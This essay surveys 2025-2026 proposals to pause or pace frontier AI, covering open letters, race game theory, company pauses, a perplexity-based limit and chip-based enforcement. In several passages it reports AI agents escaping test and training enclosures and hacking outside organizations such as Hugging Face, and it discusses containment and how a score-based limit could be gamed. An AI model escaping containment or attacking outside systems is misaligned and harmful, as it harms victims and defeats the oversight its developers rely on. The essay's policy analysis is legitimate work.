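The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 22, 2025 was the Future of Life Institute's second attempt to stop a kind of AI development (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). This time the institute set no fixed length for the halt. The statement says the prohibition on developing superintelligence should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute had collected 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

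The signatories had little else in common. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin), lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. Some defense specialists have since supported the idea. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, argued in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (Browne, 2026) that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

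The signatories called for a prohibition, but their proposal is a pause because it would end when stated conditions were met. Russell described it as neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the principle, since aircraft makers also have to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. But aviation has regulators who decide when the evidence is good enough, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Hinton and Bengio have disagreed with LeCun about the danger for years, so that judgment could depend on how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows.

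The statement also leaves unclear which work would have to stop. Nobody has built superintelligence, and a developer could truthfully describe each new model as a somewhat better assistant until one turned out to be superintelligent. The organizers also used two definitions. On the statement's page, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but in the press release it has to outperform them only at most tasks, a threshold a machine would reach sooner. To enforce the prohibition, a government would need a rule about something it can observe before the machine exists, such as the compute used in a training run. The statement has no such rule, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does.

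### The employees' petition

In a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 people inside the AI companies asked for help on July 28, 2026. akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026), made that day, shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman did not, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

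A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. News reports linked the petition to that attack, but its signatories wrote about automated AI research instead. They said AI companies might be close to achieving it, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

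The signatories ask for the means to slow down but do not commit to using them. AFP's report, carried by ARY News, described the letter as a call for government help in slowing the release of advanced models, which goes further than the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz explained that the drafters worded the letter carefully so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. They separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, replaced "pause" with the less familiar "pacing", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers.

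The signatories disagreed about whether to stop AI development. One from OpenAI, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Like the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, the two had signed the same text for different reasons.

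Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the signatures with employee counts from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but they cover only the first day, and senior researchers were heavily represented. They are also minimum estimates of support, since many employees may not have seen the petition or may have feared for their jobs.

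Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately, and the engineers would not begin by praising its potential to improve commutes. He also doubted that security measures could contain a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought stronger wording would have meant fewer signatures.

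Both are probably right, and the choice depends on what the petition was for. A text meant to inform the public should describe the danger as its authors see it, but this one was meant to show Washington that employees of rival companies would accept a slowdown that applied to all of them, so the number and rank of the signatories mattered more. The White House accord of September 2026 did not give the signatories what they had asked for, since it dealt with each company's own safeguards.

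### Containment instead of a halt

The scientists' letter of October 13, 2026 is the most specific of the six. Its signatories, who numbered 463 according to dpa-AFX, did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* counts three victims each for Anthropic's and Google's models. dpa-AFX reported that the attack on Hugging Face alone involved more than 1,200 agents.

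*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) recommended that organizations keep models capable of hacking in highly secure enclosures, beginning by disconnecting them from the internet altogether (air-gapping). It also called for an international body to work out safe ways of giving such models more access. Developers would have to report every containment failure to that body, and the reports would eventually become public.

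An air gap is a familiar measure that a company can adopt in an afternoon and an inspector can check. But without the internet, an agent can't look up documentation or install the software it needs. The recommendation covers organizations that deploy models as well as those that test them. Customers reach hosted models through the internet, so applying the recommendation strictly to models already in use would cut off most of their users. The signatories presumably did not intend this, since they also discussed how to limit what internet-connected models may do, but they did not explain which models could stay online.

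LeCun did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories had largely allowed for this view, writing that the incidents could be seen as evidence of poor alignment or as lapses in ordinary security, and that both needed fixing. Better containment would be worth building in either case. That may be why the letter attracted so many computer security researchers, who would not necessarily have signed a warning about extinction.

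The AI industry had published its own letter on security in August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more widespread and urged hospitals, water plants and other possible victims to strengthen their defenses. The scientists placed the first duty on the developers. Hospitals did not release the agents that got loose, though they do need better defenses against any attacker.

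### Tallinn and the charge of hype

In early December 2026, Jaan Tallinn asked for more than the October signatories had. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* reports that he told the BBC he expected human extinction within a few years if nobody acted to keep AI under control.

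Tallinn said that models were already helping to create more capable models and that this cycle had to stop. He called for a moratorium on further training, during which people could keep using existing models. In April 2023, he had told the Estonian newspaper Postimees, for its profile *Jaan Tallinn*, that GPT-4 was harmless in itself but that only more money and electricity separated it from something that could displace people. He was then asking for a six-month pause. By 2026 he wanted training to stay stopped until people were better prepared for the next step. He thought no government understood what was coming.

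His investments invite suspicion. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on the stock market on November 19, in the largest such sale in history, according to Infobae. *Jaan Tallinn*, published by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reports two common charges against AI leaders who give such warnings. Some critics think these leaders are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Others think they want rules that would protect the largest companies from competitors.

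The second charge fits Tallinn's proposal better than the first charge does. If all training stopped while existing models stayed on sale, Anthropic would keep its customers, save the cost of training and face no new rival. But investors paid for growth, and a company forbidden to improve its product would probably be worth much less to them. Tallinn has said that he invested because he considered AI a threat, and he was warning about it long before Anthropic existed. His motives don't determine whether he is right about machines that build better machines.

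The Decoder reports that LeCun made a related accusation against Amodei in 2025, calling it "intellectually dishonest" to warn of the dangers of human-level AI while building it. That is a strong objection to the conduct of someone who believes the warning, but it gives no reason to think the warning is false. A more useful test of sincerity is whether people ask for something that would cost them money. The 2023 extinction statement fails this test because the companies that signed gave up nothing. The employees' petition does slightly better, since a working way to slow or stop AI development could one day be used on the signatories' own projects.

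### Marches and polls

Street protests have stayed small. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 300 people marched in February 2026 from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Hundreds marched again in November with the campaign group Pause AI UK. Chris, a 33-year-old protester, wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. Between the two marches, several company heads had called for slower development, but not a pause.

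Polls suggest that far more people sympathize with these calls than march for them. A US survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The survey does not support that claim, because people who did not choose the status quo may have wanted light regulation or had no opinion. The figure closest to his claim is 64%.

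Even the 64% comes from a question that favors one answer, since few people would choose to build a machine before anyone knew it was safe. The question as the institute reported it includes no drawbacks of waiting, such as a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead, and support would probably fall if it did. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked Americans a more neutral question in June 2025. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited, but someone worried about cheating in schools would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Both polls predate the hacking incidents and public alarm of 2026.

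### What a letter can change

The simplest test of a letter is whether people did what it called for. By that test, the 2015 research letter succeeded and the pause letter failed completely. The research letter's effect is unusually easy to trace because the organization that published it also gave out the research money.

Defenders of the pause letter can answer that it changed the debate. In October 2023, when Russell, Hinton, Bengio and others published a further set of recommendations, Russell told TIME that governments now understood that the risks were real, which they had not a year earlier. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the meantime, and ministers could try both for themselves. Britain announced the task force that became its AI Security Institute in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted it. Showing that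 the letter did would require minutes or memoirs in which officials mention it, or rules that use its wording.

A letter can also work without changing anyone's mind. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its superintelligence statement was meant to create "common knowledge", which means that people know others share their opinion. An engineer who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and 1,134 signatures remove that fear. This effect can be tested, because people should then say or do things they had avoided. Amodei and Altman did call for a slower pace within two months of the petition. But Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House, and his company had helped word the petition, so it may have reflected a change more than caused one.

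Coxon's resignation post had no co-signatories and no list of demands, yet it drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Researchers had been publishing warnings about extinction, with famous signatories, for more than three years. Coxon's post may have reached people because he gave up a job to write it, or because the Hugging Face attack had already frightened them.

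## Why companies do not stop alone, and what they did in 2026

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, and each company suspended some work for a few weeks that autumn, but the leading companies kept releasing more capable models. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while its rivals also benefit from the added safety and take some of its customers. A simple game theory model shows when this imbalance is enough to keep every company racing, and what could change that.

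### A race between two developers

Suppose that two equally able developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. The profits at stake are worth 100. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and its probability is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. Multiplying each developer's profit by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these expected payoffs:

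| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

If B slows down, A gets 45 by slowing down too, but 64 by racing. If B races, A gets 16 by slowing down and 35 by racing. Racing is A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race, and they end up with 35 each instead of 45 and three times the risk of catastrophe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

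The table counts only the developers' profits. When A races against a slower B, the risk to everyone else doubles from 10% to 20%, but A has no financial reason to care about that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this effect from two other reasons to race: wanting to take the prize from a rival and wanting it sooner. Making a developer pay for the harm it risks would give it a financial reason to care about the risk to others, but it might still race to beat its rival.

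A greater danger can change the outcome. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 50% if one developer races and 70% if both do. Racing while the rival slows down now brings only 40, less than the 45 from slowing down together. But if the rival races, a developer still gets more by racing (15) than by slowing down (10). Each does best by copying the other, so both could race or both could slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the probability with both racing were 90%, slowing down would be better whatever the rival did.

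*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a more realistic model, in which two firms can change their speed at any time. The firms race when the hazard is low, while at intermediate levels both racing and pacing are stable. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology.

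In such models, developers decide whether to race based on how dangerous they believe AI is. A company that puts the risk at 2% will race even if the true figure is 50%. Frightening incidents can therefore slow a race without any agreement, but only if the people in charge take them as evidence about their own AI systems.

A law can also change the payoffs. In the first table, a developer always gains 19 more by racing than by slowing down, so a fine of more than 19 would make slowing down the better choice if every offender were caught. If the government caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 38.

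If developers can reliably verify what each other is doing, each can promise to slow down for as long as its rival does. Their realistic options are then to slow down together, for a payoff of 45 each, or race together, for 35 each. But detection has to be fast. Suppose the developers earn these payoffs every quarter. Compared with slowing down together, a secret racer gains 19 a quarter until its rival finds out, then loses 10 a quarter because both are racing. If the rival finds out after one quarter, the next two quarters of losses cancel the gain. If the rival takes a year, cancelling the gain takes nearly two more years, and if AI is rapidly improving itself, the race may be over by then.

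### What "Racing to the Precipice" adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating it.

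The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, a quantity called enmity, e. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can calculate how safe it can be and still win. Let s be the leader's safety, d its lead in ability and e the enmity between the teams. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and winning is then worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore undercut the leader whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest level of safety at which the leader still wins. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to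 40%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

In the model, more teams make the danger worse, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in ability. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. Two teams that discover they are almost level will cut their safety almost to zero, whereas teams that are guessing have less reason to cut so much. This is a reason to worry about companies publishing how advanced they are before they have agreed on any limit. It is not an argument against verifying a slowdown, because the teams in the model have no agreement to verify.

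The model probably exaggerates the danger, since real developers can negotiate, governments can intervene and everyone can learn from a near miss. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner gains and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, racing isn't in a developer's own interest.

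Whether a country does better by racing or by observing a moratorium depends on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries. In the model, a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and a moratorium is completely safe. Winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two evenly matched countries both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that was certain to win by racing alone could expect 0.85, so racing is the worse choice if W is below 0.3. But if the winner takes everything (W = 1), the moratorium is worth only 0.5, and racing looks much better.

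People do not always make such calculations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their early choices, their opponents' behavior and the fear of falling behind drove them to choose unsafe development, while their appetite for risk did not explain these choices. The participants were not running AI companies, but the finding suggests that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones would not be enough.

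### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's plan

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he argued that staying at a company keeps the race going. This argument is hard to apply to one person, since Anthropic could replace him, but racing would become more expensive if many skilled employees left. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

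Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, a few days after Coxon resigned. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two of work on the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

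His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, as the race model would predict, because being inspected hurts a company much less than falling behind.

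Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

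Altman explained a few days later that pacing did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports a statement in which he accepted that pacing would make progress slower than it could be, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before each large reinforcement-learning run likely to make a model much more capable.

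On the same day as Anthropic, OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Amodei would see this as what he calls a race to the top. In his November essay, he wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, the payoff table leaves out a real benefit of being careful, because safety helps a company hire. The effect should be strongest for measures that do little to weaken a company's competitive position, such as admitting evaluators, and weaker for measures like a six-month delay.

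Companies have found it harder than they expected to accommodate even the evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing good things but had not given evaluators full employee-like access, because they had trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can't see everything may still catch a company breaking its word, but rivals will be less willing to rely on the findings.

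### Two companies stop some of their work

OpenAI slowed its training in August. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training enclosure. The company says it did this "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security after the Hugging Face attack.

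OpenAI paused without waiting for a rival to do the same or a law to require it, so the prediction that no company will stop alone is too strong. But its own systems were at risk, and another incident could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. Even a company that cared only about itself would have good reasons to stop for a danger like that. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pause did not keep it from competing.

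Anthropic's measures of November 30 were broader. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It had also put off full internal use of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones. The Straits Times reports that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

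Anthropic now waits 14 days before a frontier model can help build its successors, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He was probably willing to make the legal wait so much longer because it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. The six-week pause in pretraining would put them off by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the pause, so Anthropic can use a better method when pretraining resumes.

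In the same model, a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. The delay to white-collar automation is longer because there would be a wait after each improved model. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on a particular view of how AI will speed up its own development, but they illustrate how a short wait applied to every generation can slow progress more than a longer delay to one training run.

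The six-week delay might also have been a small sacrifice for Anthropic. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators who could see how Anthropic was using its chips could settle the question.

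Moving employees is harder to dismiss. Nolan reports that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The transfers slow work on new capabilities for as long as the employees stay in their new jobs.

Anthropic's behavior fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice* fairly well. In that model, a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic gave up part of its lead but stayed in the race. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, but one day's trading shows little about the eventual cost of delay.

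Amodei wants a slowdown but rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he believes safe AI is possible or how he would find out if he was wrong.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, gave the clearest defense of continuing. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the technology first, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make the world more dangerous. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can believe it is the careful one. If Anthropic and OpenAI both believe this, at least one of them will be wrong, but both will race.

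Lifland, by contrast, thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is. A leading country could wait a year or two on its own without losing its lead, but its rivals would have to wait too if alignment took ten years.

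### What the competitors did

In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, points out. Hassabis's support for pacing had no obvious effect on the release schedule.

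The companies that called for restraint kept releasing models. *The Washington Post* noted this of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In the prospectus for its stock-market launch, Anthropic told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers write such documents to protect a company from lawsuits, and Anthropic did announce a delay soon afterward, but the prospectus made clear that the call for a slower industry was not a promise by Anthropic to slow down.

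Nobody had agreed on a maximum pace, so a release does not prove that a company broke its word. A company could honestly claim to be pacing itself as long as it was moving more slowly than it could have. In its November 30 proposal, OpenAI tried to replace that vague standard with a number.

### A limit measured in perplexity

Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity to measure how close a model was to a limit, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on November 22 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

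Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. For each fragment of text, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Over N fragments, the log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. Pachocki published scores measured on OpenAI's own code. The last column below uses natural logarithms to convert them into the typical probability the model gave to the right fragment.

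| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A developer can track this number while a model is still in training and stop before it crosses a limit. Perplexity should also reflect gains from better training methods, which a cap on compute would not account for. Pachocki thinks AI could find much better pretraining methods as early as 2027, which would let a developer build a far more capable model without using more compute.

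But perplexity doesn't measure capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much better at difficult problems. An industry agreement in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

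Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into different fragments and train on different material. Microsoft, which had special access to OpenAI's data, made the comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on that data and dividing the text in the same way. It reported a score of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might have to report a related measure, bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model divides text. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

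Pachocki lists two other weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at a given score. The lowest achievable score is also unknown, because no reader, however intelligent, could predict some text. As models approach it, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence, so a limit would need to become more precise as the danger increased.

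A binding limit would also give a developer that wanted to continue a reason to score badly. Companies now try to get the lowest score they can on these tests, where lower is better. Under a limit, a developer could leave computer code out of pretraining, do poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program later. Inspectors would need to examine the training as well as the score.

Constantin notes that OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit, named anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki's post left the safety milestone undefined, though he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. Without those details, publishing the scores mainly shows competitors how far ahead OpenAI is. In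 *Racing to the Precipice*, that kind of information makes a race more dangerous. The same scores could help stop a race if the companies agreed on a limit first.

### What governments offered instead

Trump refused to support a slowdown. He said that whoever wins with AI wins, in effect claiming that the winner's advantage is nearly total. Racing looks best under that assumption. According to Alberto, Altman responded by suggesting that a deal could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

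On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to accept audits and other checks and to develop common safety standards. Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord doesn't limit the speed of development. Audits could provide some of the information needed for a joint slowdown, but as long as companies can race without penalty, they have as much incentive to do so as before.

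A law could impose a penalty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members of Congress had made by December 4, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities, such a rule would not by itself restrict recursive self-improvement inside the companies.

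The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, so companies would have to pay for some of the harm that the payoff table leaves out. But it was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents.

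Chinese officials and state media treated the call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Alberto reports that President Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. China has little reason to accept a slowdown if the terms guarantee that it stays behind.

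The United States and China did agree on a smaller measure. In September, the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but it could help prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, and it would give officials some practice sharing information they would rather keep secret.

### Who would benefit from a slowdown

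Many critics think the companies' proposals would mostly help the companies themselves. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that only the largest developers could afford the lawyers to deal with new rules, so they would write those rules and shut others out, which economists call regulatory capture. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

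The charge is more justified for some rules than for others. Large companies can easily afford audits and risk reports, so requiring them of everyone could protect incumbents. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier instead holds back the leaders while the companies behind them catch up. A power to block releases would probably be hardest on open-weight developers, who can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. Palihapitiya therefore has a stronger case against that power than against the waiting period.

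Amodei's wider program does not look like an attempt to escape regulation. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with that law. He also opposed a 2025 attempt to prevent states from regulating AI. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't fully refute the charge, because a company can accept costly rules if they cost its competitors more. Le Pogam's question about who controls the regulator is still a good one, and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in the answer.

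The timing also made people suspicious. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its stock-market launch, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. The timing fits the charge that such warnings are advertising, but Amodei's warning also invited new laws and investigations shortly before investors decided what Anthropic was worth. He had been writing about AI risk since 2016, long before he had shares to sell.

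Chatbot subscribers raised a different objection on September 18, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Competitors that agreed to delay better products could save money on development while their customers went without, and outsiders might struggle to distinguish that from a joint slowdown for safety.

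Similar public statements do not amount to an agreement, and the companies' behavior that autumn hardly suggests they had one. But the threat of a lawsuit could discourage the detailed talks a real slowdown would require. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said companies could start without one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

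A legal speed limit on AI development would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with one another. It would also protect a careful company from losing customers to a less careful one. This would only work if the government could detect violations.

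## How a halt on training new models could be enforced

A government that wanted to enforce a ban on training new models would probably do it by controlling AI chips. Training also requires data, skilled people and good ideas, but data and ideas are easy to copy, and people can move. AI chips come from a handful of factories, and a data center with hundreds of thousands of them is hard to hide because it uses about as much power as a small city.

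*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the AI chip supply chain depends on. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could build a competing one secretly or quickly.

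It is also much easier to stop a model's training than to control the model afterward. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Inspectors need to watch some very large data centers to prevent training, but they may have to watch every office with a server rack once the model exists.

### What the draft treaty would require

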